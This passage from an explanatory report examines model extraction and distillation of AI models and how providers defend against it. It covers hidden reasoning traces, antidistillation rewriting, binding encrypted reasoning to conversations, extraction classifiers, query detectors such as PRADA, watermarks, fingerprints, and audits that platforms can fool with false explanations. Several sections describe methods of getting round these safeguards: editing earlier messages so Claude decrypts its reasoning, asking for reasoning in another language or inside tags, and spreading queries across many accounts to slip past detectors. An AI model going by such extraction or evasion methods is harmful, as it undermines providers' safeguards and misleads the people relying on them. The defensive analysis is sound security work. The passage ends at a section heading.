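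Anthropic measured how much summaries withhold by training student models on either the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 or summaries of them. 许 reported the results in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems.

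The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone because the problems are public, and any that a student may have seen in earlier training should have helped both students about equally. How much the summaries leaked also depends on the student's score before distillation. Summaries would have provided 72% of the improvement available from full traces if the student started at 50%, but only 17% if it started at 70%.

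An observer can also try to rebuild the missing reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and trained a separate model to turn its answers and summaries into full-length reasoning traces. These invented traces did not have to match GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning to be useful. A small Qwen model trained on them scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone.

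A simpler method is to ask the model to explain its finished answers, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing. Summarizing the model's reasoning doesn't stop this, because the model gives the explanation as an ordinary answer.

Customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read. If a coding agent deleted the wrong file, the programmer would want to find the step where it went wrong, and a summary may leave that step out.

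### Traces that teach badly

A provider can change a trace rather than hide it, so that people can still follow it but a student model learns less from it. Researchers call this antidistillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works while the teacher model is writing. It uses a stand-in for the student to estimate which reasonable next tokens would make the trace less useful for training, then makes the teacher more likely to pick them.

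Other methods rewrite a finished trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) introduces PART, which removes the model's remarks to itself and reorders its intermediate conclusions. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17% on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, after training on the original traces, and 46.8%, or about two questions fewer, after training on the rewritten ones. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that simply instructing a language model to rewrite the traces had a strong effect against distillation and did not make the answers less accurate.

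These methods are less useful if an observer can recognise and discard the altered traces. The US agencies reported in September that Chinese companies already checked for answers that a provider had deliberately made worse. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) address this in *Hiding in Plain Sight* with traces that weaken a student model but still read coherently. They say competing methods fail to do this. Even an undetected change might not survive, because an observer can have another model rewrite every trace before training on it. Zhipu used Claude to clean up traces it had already collected.

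Honest readers receive a trace that the provider has deliberately altered. Someone checking a calculation may not mind, as long as the steps are valid, but the programmer with the missing file needs the steps the model actually took, in order.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

A summary protects the full reasoning only if the encrypted version stays unreadable. Until this summer, the encrypted blocks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent to customers also worked outside the conversations they came from.

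Panfilov and colleagues propose two fixes. In one, the provider would keep the reasoning on its own servers and send the customer only a random identifier. Outsiders would then have no block to copy, but the provider would have to store far more data and run a more complicated API.

Alternatively, the provider could tie each block to its origin by putting an identifier for the user or conversation inside the block before encrypting it. It would also attach an authentication code, a short value calculated from a secret key and the exact text of the conversation so far. When the block came back, the provider would recalculate the code from the conversation sent with it. If someone had changed an earlier message or moved the block to another conversation, the codes would differ and the provider would reject the block.

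Anthropic still sends blocks to customers but now restricts where they work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article, explains that users could previously edit the conversation before a block to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. The new restrictions tie each block to three things:

| Tied to | Where the restriction applies | What happens after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier messages, instructions and tools | All accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; accounts created since 31 August on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | The API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option |
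| The model | Each model can read blocks from only some of the others | The API drops the block |
| The account | Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | The API drops the block |

When the API drops a block, Claude answers without that reasoning.

The restrictions leave some gaps. Accounts created before 31 August can still edit earlier messages on Opus 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because abuse was most concentrated among them, but that gives distillers a reason to seek out old ones. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, shows that older models such as Opus 4.8 can still read one another's blocks. Other safeguards seem to cover at least part of this gap, since Panfilov and colleagues could no longer carry out their attacks after warning the providers.

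Honest developers also edit conversations. Their programs may replace old messages with a summary to save space, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic now offers ways to do some of this without breaking the link between a reasoning block and its conversation. Developers can instead let the API drop the affected blocks, but Anthropic warns that Claude may then write significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. Removing private data is also harder now, because a developer who deletes a password from a conversation must also delete every reasoning block after the password first appeared.

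The account restriction clearly benefits users. If a programmer publishes a log without realising that a block contains a password, a stranger with an unrelated account can't use Claude to read it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), describes this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A 90 percent cut still leaves a distiller with ten times as much data as a 99 percent cut.

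Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the defences would look more successful if a distiller found a route it hadn't noticed. The figure also covers several measures that Anthropic introduced at about the same time, including classifiers that block suspicious requests, so it is unclear how much the restrictions on blocks contributed. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, similarly combines protecting exact reasoning traces with model training, detection and enforcement.

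### The gaming argument

Operators of rankers and filters often worry more about people learning the rule and adjusting to it than about people copying it. Google's head of Search made this argument when she wrote that fighting spam depends on obscurity. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, turned the argument into a mathematical model.

The platform first chooses a rule, f. A person with true features x can then present different features, y, at a cost of c(x, y). The person chooses whichever y gives the largest

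payoff = value of the decision f(y) − c(x, y)

The change alters what the platform sees but not what it wants to know, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

A hypothetical lender scores applicants from 0 to 100. Everyone with a true score of 60 or more will repay, and nobody else will. Approval is worth £525 to an applicant, and raising a score artificially costs £50 a point, so it is worth paying for ten extra points (£500) to get approved, but not eleven (£550).

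If the lender announces a cut-off of 60, applicants with true scores of 50 to 59 buy enough points to reach it, and the lender approves people who won't repay. Hardt and colleagues propose choosing a rule that accounts for this reaction. If the lender announces a cut-off of 70 instead, applicants with true scores of 60 to 69 buy enough points to qualify, but those below 60 would have to spend too much, so the lender makes no mistakes even though everyone knows the rule.

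Honest borrowers pay for that accuracy. Someone with a true score of 60 is already creditworthy but has to spend £500 to prove it. The lender also has to know what it costs to game the score. If the price fell to £25 a point, applicants could afford 21 points, and anyone with a true score of 49 or more would get a loan.

Secrecy could avoid this waste. If nobody knew the cut-off was 60 or tried to guess it, nobody would buy points, and every decision would be right. But seven well-chosen applications are enough to find a cut-off on this scale, and once people knew it, the lender would start approving applicants with true scores in the fifties.

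### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Applicants who don't know a rule may still guess it, and their guesses can hurt the lender. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who estimate a hidden rule from other people's results. It defines the "price of opacity" as the platform's error rate when the rule is hidden minus its error rate when the same rule is public.

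Suppose the lender uses the cut-off of 70 but keeps it secret. It has 1,000 applicants, including 20 at each true score from 60 to 69.

| What applicants believe the cut-off is | Who buys points | Good borrowers refused | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (correct) | True scores of 60–69 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | True scores of 55–64 | 200 | 20 percentage points |
| 75 | True scores of 65–74 | 100 | 10 percentage points |

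When applicants guess too low, some good borrowers buy too few points and others think they need none. When they guess too high, those with true scores of 60 to 64 give up because they can't afford to reach 75. In both cases the lender refuses people who would have repaid. It would have approved them all if it had published the rule.

The price of opacity can also be negative. If the cut-off is a secret 60 and applicants don't try to guess it, secrecy keeps bad borrowers out. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy makes decisions worse under certain conditions. To tell whether secrecy would help or hurt its decisions, a lender would need to know how applicants form their guesses. Secrecy may also favour applicants who know several recent borrowers and can learn from their results.

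### Which signals can people fake?

Both models assume that people can change what an algorithm sees. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can do this in far fewer situations than companies and governments claim. They ask how closely a signal is tied to the quality it stands for, how easily people can change the signal, and whether changing it would lead to a wrong decision.

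A borrower who learns that missed payments count heavily may start paying on time. This changes the signal but also makes the borrower a better risk, so the lender has no reason to regret the disclosure. Borrowers who learn that the age of their oldest bank account counts can't change it. But a spammer who learns that a filter penalises the word "unsub" can easily delete the word without making the message any less spam.

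A platform can therefore decide separately whether to disclose each signal. The lender could tell applicants how much their payment history matters while withholding a signal that they could buy cheaply. A platform has more to withhold about a spam filter, because a spammer controls almost everything in a message and can send thousands of variations to see which get through. The risk of gaming is a good reason to withhold a particular detail only if the platform can explain how people would use it to game the system.

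### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers often distrust systems that depend on a secret design. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle and publish their designs so that others can look for mistakes. Users keep only a short random key secret, and they can replace it if it leaks.

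The encrypted reasoning blocks show the value of outside review. According to Panfilov and colleagues, as of July no provider had published a detailed description of how it encrypted the blocks. Green had warned the providers in May that the blocks could be reused, but says they did not accept that this affected security. The fault lay in the design, so exploiting it did not require stealing a key. If the providers had published the design, cryptographers might have found the fault before customers put so many blocks in public repositories.

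A spam filter's learned weights are the closest thing it has to a cipher's key, but they are easier to discover and harder to replace. A good cipher can encrypt billions of messages without revealing its key, while a linear formula can reveal a new weight with every answer. A leaked key can be replaced with any other random key, but a filter's weights have to fit real spam. A retrained filter will therefore usually resemble the old one, so a copy of last month's filter is still a useful guide for spammers.

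Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore not a reason for a platform to publish its filter and keep only the key secret. It does suggest that the platform should plan for outsiders learning the design. The platform can rely more on signals that are hard to fake and frequently change those that are easy to fake. Proofpoint's best reply to the theft of its scores was that it updated its spam rules every five minutes.

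### X's published code

X has tested the gaming argument in public by releasing its ranking code more than once. It first did so on 31 March 2023, when the service was still called Twitter. The company held back its training data, the parameters of its models, and code that it thought would help people manipulate the service. It did disclose the weights that its ranker gave to different predicted actions, and some of them had changed considerably by the release of August 2026:

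| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Someone still using the 2023 weights would think that a reply was worth 27 likes, when it is now worth ten.

Soon after the first release, the ranking algorithm received an entry in the CVE register, CVE-2023-29218. According to the entry, groups of accounts could damage someone's reputation score by agreeing to unfollow, mute, block and report them, and people had done this in March and April 2023. The code came out on 31 March, so some of the abuse had probably begun before outsiders could read it. Publication gave both attackers and critics a precise description of the weakness, but did not create it. The company replied that letting negative reactions affect ranking was a deliberate design decision and not a vulnerability.

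In August 2026, X again withheld its full ranking model and its instructions for detecting reply spam. Without the model, people can do less with the published weights. Authors cannot add 20 to their scores by copying their own links, because that weight applies to a prediction about each reader. To raise that prediction, an author needs to know what affects it, which depends on the withheld parameters. The weights do show what X wants to encourage, and people can also use that information to criticise the company.

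The spam filter's published 1,000-follower threshold is much easier to exploit. A spammer can avoid the filter with no extra effort by replying only in threads started by accounts below that threshold. By Cofone and Strandburg's criteria, X had a better reason to withhold this number than to withhold any of its ranking weights.

X could measure the effect of publishing that number by comparing spam in threads started by accounts with just under and just over 1,000 followers, before and after August. If spam had moved to threads started by accounts below the threshold, publishing the number would have done real harm, which X could reduce by changing the number.

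## Can a platform detect extraction and stop it?

If a platform makes each answer less informative, an observer has to send more queries, which gives the platform more chances to notice the extraction. The platform can check who opens an account, how much they use it and what they ask for. A determined observer can get past each of these checks, but doing so costs money.

### Accounts and rate limits

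A provider can ask new customers for a phone number, a payment card or proof that their company exists. The Chinese companies in the 2026 campaigns avoided such checks by buying access through proxy services. Identity checks also don't stop a company from buying logged conversations from a data vendor, as SenseTime did. Stricter checks would make false accounts more expensive but also turn away honest developers who lack the required documents.

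A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send, which works well against one person with one account. The attack that copied two layers of the LeNet-5 network took 2.1 billion queries. At 1,000 queries a day per account, sending them would take more than 5,700 years with one account, but 84 days with 25,000 accounts.

Distillers may stay well below a platform's daily usage limit. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account. A limit low enough to affect those accounts would also cut off many programmers by midday.

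The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking at the pattern of use as well as the amount, and watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions used far more heavily than normal, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. These signs can catch a careless distiller, but a new customer with a large archive to process would look much the same.

### Classifiers that read each request

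Some requests are suspicious no matter who sends them. Anthropic runs a classifier to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to 许, it has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language and to write reasoning inside particular tags. Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

The classifier works in two stages, a design that Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains for an earlier safeguard. The first stage uses little compute, checks everything, and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it does not refuse anyone.

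In an invented example, a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are extraction attempts. The first stage flags 95% of those attempts and 5% of other requests. The second stage confirms 95% of the attempts it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the other requests.

| | Extraction attempts | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 950 | About 500,000 |
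| Flagged by both stages | About 900 | About 10,000 |

The two stages together catch 90% of extraction attempts and wrongly flag only 0.1% of other requests. But only about 900 of the 10,900 final flags, roughly 8%, are correct, because ordinary requests are far more common than extraction attempts. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests were extraction attempts, about 90% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A provider therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct from the false-positive rate alone.

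A platform can do much better by waiting for several flags before it acts on an account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and ten of those accounts send all the extraction attempts. If the platform acts only on accounts with at least five flags in a day, it would catch all ten. If false alarms fall at random, it would wrongly accuse an honest account about once every five months.

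False alarms probably don't occur independently. A teacher who keeps asking a model to explain its reasoning could trigger the same one repeatedly. Distillers can also spread their requests more thinly across accounts. If 1,000 accounts each sent one extraction attempt among 99 ordinary requests, hardly any of them would reach five flags.

#### Checking answers and charging for refusals

A provider can also check what the model writes before the customer receives it. OpenAI's classifiers scan the instructions that a model sends to software tools, because an observer might get the model to hide its reasoning there. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that withholding reasoning from customers often removes their first sign that an automated task is going wrong.

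In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI used six attacking models. These rates reflect several defences together, including linking each block of reasoning to its conversation.

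At a 0.2% success rate, an observer needs about 500 attempts for each success, up from about two before. The increase matters little if failed attempts are free. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake, which in the illustrative example would number about 10,000 a day.

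### Detectors that compare queries

A platform can't detect extraction by checking requests one at a time if each request is harmless on its own. Every application in the search for the lender's cut-off could have come from a real customer, and only the sequence was suspicious. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that looks for such sequences and tested it on image classifiers, long before the campaigns against language models.

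PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the closest earlier image that came from the same client and that the model put in the same category. For an honest client, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. Many extraction attacks change an image by a fixed amount to see how the answer changes, so the same few distances keep recurring. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and scores how well the rest fit a bell curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

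On a classifier for handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, with no false alarms. Both attacks began with 100 natural images, so PRADA caught them 20 and 30 queries after they switched to artificial ones. Another attack, which began with random images, went undetected for 5,560 queries.

Extraction was harder to detect with road signs. The threshold that avoided all false alarms missed one attack. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries. But it also caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive pictures of a sign it was approaching, because those pictures, like an attacker's, differed only slightly from one another.

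An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues found that this took three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries. In one case, 1,600 attack queries needed 14,274 dummies. An attacker who has a large collection of natural images may not need dummies. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is not sensitive enough to detect attacks that send ordinary photographs from other datasets.

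An attacker can evade PRADA even more simply by using more accounts. PRADA examines each client separately, so 20 accounts could send 80 queries each and complete the 1,600-query attack without triggering the test. The platform could combine their queries, but it would first have to work out which accounts belong together. If it combined queries from unrelated customers, their different interests could distort the distances and cause a false alarm.

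### A limit on watching queries alone

A better design than PRADA might catch more extraction. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asked what any detector of this kind could guarantee. These detectors, called observational defences, look for extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. A defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches and stops clients who are reverse engineering it.

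Karchmer proved that, for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, no efficient defence can be sound and satisfy even a basic form of completeness. Here "reasonably small" and "efficient" mean that the tree's size and the defence's running time grow no faster than a power of the problem's size. The proof depends on an unproven cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise.

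Suppose someone holds a secret string of bits, such as 1011. You choose some of the positions, and they tell you whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Four well-chosen questions reveal all four bits. But if a random tenth of the answers are wrong, there is no known fast method for finding a long string. Karchmer needs a strong version of the assumption that no such method exists, in which even some far slower algorithms fail.

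An attacker can use this difficulty to hide extraction. In what Karchmer calls a covert learning attack, the attacker mixes useful queries with random-looking noise. The platform would have to solve something like the noisy puzzle to tell these queries from honest ones. The attacker can still make sense of the answers because they created the noise. They don't need to know how the defence works, and they can choose all the queries in advance.

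The theorem is relevant to services such as the credit-risk decision tree that Tramèr and colleagues copied from BigML. It does not cover large language models in general or give the number of queries needed to copy that tree. The disguised queries also have to match honest traffic. One of Karchmer's extensions handles inputs whose features vary independently, but a real applicant's income and debts are usually related.

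The theorem does not apply if a platform uses evidence other than the queries. The lender could ask for a payslip with each application and check it with the employer, which would stop an observer from inventing incomes. An online platform can look at payment details and network addresses.

### Linking accounts and banning them

A provider can also link accounts by their payment methods and timing, as Anthropic did with the campaigns it disclosed in February. An account that looks harmless on its own can look suspicious if its payment card also pays for 300 others.

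Proxies also carry unrelated customers' queries, so banning a shared account may cut off people who have done nothing wrong. The ban may not stop the distiller for long either, since the proxy can replace the account.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began extracting, according to 许. DoNews reports that OpenAI has banned thousands to tens of thousands a week this year. These totals don't show how many operators were behind the accounts or how much data they got before the bans.

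A quick ban can still make extraction unprofitable. In the earlier online shop example, an account cost $5 and could send 1,000 queries a day. If the shop banned accounts after two hours, each could send only about 83 queries. The 97% copy would then need 2,400 accounts instead of 100, raising the total cost from $8,900 to $20,400, more than the fraudster could earn from it. The 90% copy would need 240 accounts and cost $9,240, but would make a $2,760 profit if the fraudster could still collect the answers in two days.

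Bans work better if distillers can't move the conversations they have collected to new accounts. Anthropic notes that tying encrypted reasoning to the account that created it makes moving them harder.

### What Anthropic's 90–99% measures

Anthropic reported in October that distillers extracted 90–99% fewer reasoning tokens after it introduced new defences. With the same effort as before, a distiller would now need between ten months and more than eight years to collect a month's worth of reasoning, and by then the model would be out of date.

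The measure leaves out Claude's ordinary answers, which are also useful for training, so it would count as a success if a distiller gave up on the hidden reasoning and collected answers instead. It also can't measure how much worse the distillers' next models will be, or how much of their activity has moved to other providers. 许 gives no figure for the share of extraction attempts that the classifier catches. A classifier could have a false-positive rate below 0.1% by flagging almost nothing, so that rate alone is little evidence of its value.

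The reduction is still plausible, because Anthropic closed a route that researchers had independently demonstrated, and it gave up revenue to do so. It said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It acknowledged that distillers are paying customers, so a provider that does nothing keeps their revenue and avoids the cost of defences. It also urged other developers to adopt similar defences, because otherwise distillers can switch to a less protected model.

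### Altering a suspect's answers

Distillers who are banned know they need a new account. The US agencies recommend that platforms "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation, which is less obvious than a ban and makes the stolen data less useful. A distiller who doesn't notice keeps paying for answers that make the student model worse.

But distillers do check for altered answers, and some alterations are easy to see. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling and found that answers took more computation to produce and that the reasoning trace sometimes switched to another language when the question was in English. Hartman and colleagues warn that such artefacts make altered traces statistically distinguishable from clean ones.

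Changing only a classifier's probabilities is even less effective. According to *D-ADD*, an observer can ignore the probabilities and use only the most likely label, which the platform leaves unchanged so that honest users still get the right answer.

Even if nobody notices that a model's traces have been altered, the protection may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, as its title suggests, that further training can undo such defences. Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that succeeds, so it could remove bad habits that a student model learned from altered traces.

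The greater problem is the harm to innocent customers. If the provider in the illustrative example altered the answer to every flagged request, about 11 in 12 altered answers would go to people who weren't extracting anything. A programmer whose request is refused can complain or use another service, but one who receives subtly worse code may put it into a product and never learn why it failed. An outside researcher given altered answers could publish false conclusions about the model.

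A provider should therefore require much stronger evidence to alter an answer than to refuse one. Several independent signs, such as repeated flags and a payment card shared by hundreds of accounts, would be a better basis than a single classifier. The provider could also alter only the reasoning trace and leave the final answer correct, although this would still mislead anyone using the trace to check the work.

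### Sharing intelligence between firms

Distillers spread their queries over several providers, cloud platforms and relays, so each company sees only part of a campaign. The agencies recommend that these companies compare what they see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. After the July campaign, OpenAI passed details to the Frontier Model Forum and said that other companies' models had the same weakness.

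Companies benefit most from sharing technical details, such as the wording of an extraction prompt or the network addresses of a proxy. Each company can search its own logs for these without giving its rivals any customer's conversations. Sharing a list of suspected customers is riskier, because one company's mistake could get an innocent business banned by all the others.

Competition law may also deter companies from sharing information. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* cites unnamed people who say the companies are unsure what antitrust guidance allows them to share. This is weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable because the few companies that dominate the market would be agreeing on whom not to serve. The Frontier Model Forum's members also sell to customers who distil models with permission. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that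 it is hard to raise awareness of the abuse without discouraging legitimate use.

### Proving that a model is a copy

If extraction succeeds, the platform may still find evidence of it in the rival's product. To prepare for this, the platform can watermark its answers with a hidden pattern that a model trained on them may also learn. Zhao and colleagues list watermarking among the defences for language models.

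A platform can watermark text by putting half the vocabulary on a secret list and making its model slightly more likely to use those tokens. About 50% of the tokens in unmarked text would be on the list. Suppose a model trained on the marked answers uses listed tokens 51% of the time. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, an unrelated model would reach 51% by chance about 2% of the time, so a platform that tested 100 unrelated models would probably wrongly flag about two of them. With 100,000 tokens, the chance falls below one in a billion.

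That calculation treats each token as independent, but a text about one subject repeats the same words, so the true error rate would be higher. A distiller can also weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers before training on them.

A fingerprint needs no preparation, because it uses behaviour the model already has. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot et al., 2024) divides the process into three steps. The platform first chooses some inputs and sends them to both its own model and the suspected copy. It then converts each model's answers into a compact form or keeps them raw. Finally, it decides whether the two sets of answers are similar enough to call one model a copy, if possible by comparing them with the answers of other models.

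Suppose a platform chooses 20 questions to which its model gives an unusual wrong answer. An unrelated model has a 10% chance of making each of the same mistakes, and a copy has a 60% chance. The error rates depend on how many matches the platform requires:

| Matches required | Unrelated models wrongly accused | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0007% | 13% |

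These hypothetical rates depend heavily on the assumption that an unrelated model has a 10% chance of making each mistake. The chance could be higher, because models trained on the same web pages can learn the same mistakes. At 30%, the platform would wrongly identify about 5% of unrelated models as copies, even if it required ten matches. It therefore needs to test many models that it knows are unrelated before it accuses anyone.

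Most published fingerprints are also designed to identify a stolen model after particular kinds of change, according to Godinot and colleagues. A fingerprint that still works after the stolen model has had some extra training may not work on a different model trained on its answers.

Even a strong match doesn't show how the resemblance came about. A developer might have bought logged conversations without knowing where they came from, or collected chatbot answers that users had posted online. To prove that a particular company extracted the answers, the platform also needs account records.

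### Responding to a confirmed case

In response to the July campaign, OpenAI banned the accounts involved and fixed the fault in its encrypted reasoning. Johnson reports that it also tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls and expanded its network monitoring. Fixing the fault was essential because bans alone would have left the method available to anyone with a new account.

OpenAI also said publicly, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, that the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. Customers need that information to decide whether to change passwords or warn their own users. If the extracted text contained personal data, the platform may also have to notify the people affected. It should also let customers challenge a ban, since some accounts in a proxy's pool may belong to people who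 knew nothing about the campaign.

Platforms have limited legal options against extraction. LawAI considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law on the facts the AI companies have described, but false identities and misrepresented credentials could support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A platform that might sue should therefore keep the sign-up and payment records of banned accounts, as well as their queries.

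## Can outsiders audit an algorithm without exposing it?

Auditors and distillers send many of the same queries, so a platform that blocks one may block the other. An audit also collects information that a competitor or a spammer could use. Researchers have designed audits that reveal less, but platforms can deceive auditors. Some of the audits that are hardest to deceive come close to copying the algorithm.

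### Is an audit a leak?

Le Merrer's group at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, studies both audits and attacks. The group claims in a recruitment notice, *Post-Doctoral Research Visit F/M From AI audits to AI security*, that auditing a model in use leaks a property of the model, such as whether it treats men and women equally, and that the audit is therefore a potential threat. The notice describes research the group wants to do, not a result. ZipRecruiter (2026) carried a copy dated 20 August.

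The group argues that auditors and attackers both want to learn about a model with few queries and without attracting attention. An auditor usually wants a precise estimate of one property, while an attacker wants a picture of the whole model. But repeated audits can reveal more than a single one. An auditor might send a few queries to identify which model a platform is running, which reveals little. Someone who repeats the check every week also learns when the company updates its model, which a competitor would like to know. The group wants to rank attacks by how well they let an observer tell models apart, and to study how small attacks combine into larger ones.

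Any audit that reduces the auditor's uncertainty is a leak by definition. The size of the leak depends more on the answers the auditor collects than on the conclusion. Suppose an auditor measures the gap between a lender's approval rates for men and women to the nearest percentage point, and the gap could be anything from 0 to 20 points. The result has 21 possible values, so it carries at most 4.4 bits. But the auditor collects 400 approvals and refusals to measure it, and these can carry up to 400 bits. A fraudster would learn almost nothing from the published gap, but could use the 400 decisions to train a surrogate.

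### Bobby and Sherlock

Le Merrer and colleagues name two types of audit after police work. A "Bobby" audit is like a constable checking parked cars against the parking rules. The auditor writes a rule that any set of inputs and answers either satisfies or breaks, then sends queries until an answer breaks it. For example, a program can visit a website without clicking anything and check whether the site has recorded the visitor's consent to cookies.

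A Bobby audit reveals only whether the platform broke the rule and, if it did, an example. If 1,000 random queries turn up no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of inputs would break the rule. Some rules are too vague to check this way. For example, a program can test whether a site shows adverts to children under nine, but it can't as easily test whether the site shows them shocking videos.

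A "Sherlock" audit is an open-ended investigation. The auditor invents an input, records the algorithm's output, retrains a surrogate model and repeats until the query budget runs out. The auditor then studies the surrogate to explain how the original behaves. For example, researchers used several smartphones to collect Uber's prices and waiting times in different places, then fitted three linear models to predict how much Uber would raise its fares in the next five minutes.

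Tramèr and colleagues used much the same loop to copy logistic models from the labels the models returned. A Sherlock auditor and a competitor can therefore end up with the same surrogate and differ only in how they use it. If the auditor published the surrogate so that others could check the findings, spammers could use it to test their messages.

Some questions about an algorithm can be answered without building a surrogate. Le Merrer's *Antagonistic audits of AIs* describes a study of Twitter's shadow banning, which makes a user's posts harder to find without telling the user. Twitter had blamed a bug. If the bug struck at random, the banned accounts would be spread evenly across the network. The researchers tested about 2.5 million accounts and estimated that 2.34% were banned. Among the 703 accounts connected to one user, 45.4% were banned, or about 319 instead of the expected 16. The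 chance of that happening at random was about 1 in 10³¹⁵. This ruled out a random bug, but it didn't establish that Twitter chose its targets, since a bug could affect similar accounts.

An auditor who may end up in court has another reason to collect as little as possible. Under French law, a judge may accept evidence that infringed someone's rights if the infringement was necessary and proportionate. Le Merrer and colleagues warn that a judge is less likely to accept such evidence if a less intrusive audit would have answered the question.

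### How a platform can fool an auditor

Platforms have reasons to mislead auditors, because changing an algorithm to satisfy them can cost money. In the early 1980s, American Airlines' reservation system, Sabre, favoured the airline's flights by pushing competitors' onto the second page. According to Le Merrer, the airline's president asked Congress in 1983 why anyone would build an expensive algorithm and not bias it in their own favour. US regulators banned the practice in 1984. A platform that faces legal penalties for such bias today has more reason to hide it.

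#### A false explanation

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote algorithm to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. Suppose a lender secretly refuses everyone over 60. A 62-year-old with £3,000 in savings applies and is refused. The lender's software then finds a lawful rule that would have produced the same decision, such as refusing anyone with less than £5,000 in savings, and gives that as the reason.

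The applicant can't disprove the false reason, because their savings really are below £5,000 and the rule would have led to a refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no one can detect such a lie from a single explanation. A false reason is also easy to find, because half of all possible rules that ignore age would give this applicant the same decision.

Comparing two applications can expose a false explanation for refusing a loan. If a lender blames an applicant's £3,000 in savings but approves a 40-year-old with the same savings and otherwise identical details, savings can't have been the reason. To see how often such pairs turn up, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of bank customers. They took real customers and replaced their employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign-worker details with another customer's. The decision changed in 4.25%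 of cases, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status.

From these rates, they calculated that a user would need to test 160 pairs to be 99% sure of catching a network that used any of the four details, and 2,555 pairs for sex and status alone. Those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% would take only about 107 and 1,704 pairs. That is still a lot for one customer, and a rate limit could stop the test before it finished.

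#### Different answers for the auditor

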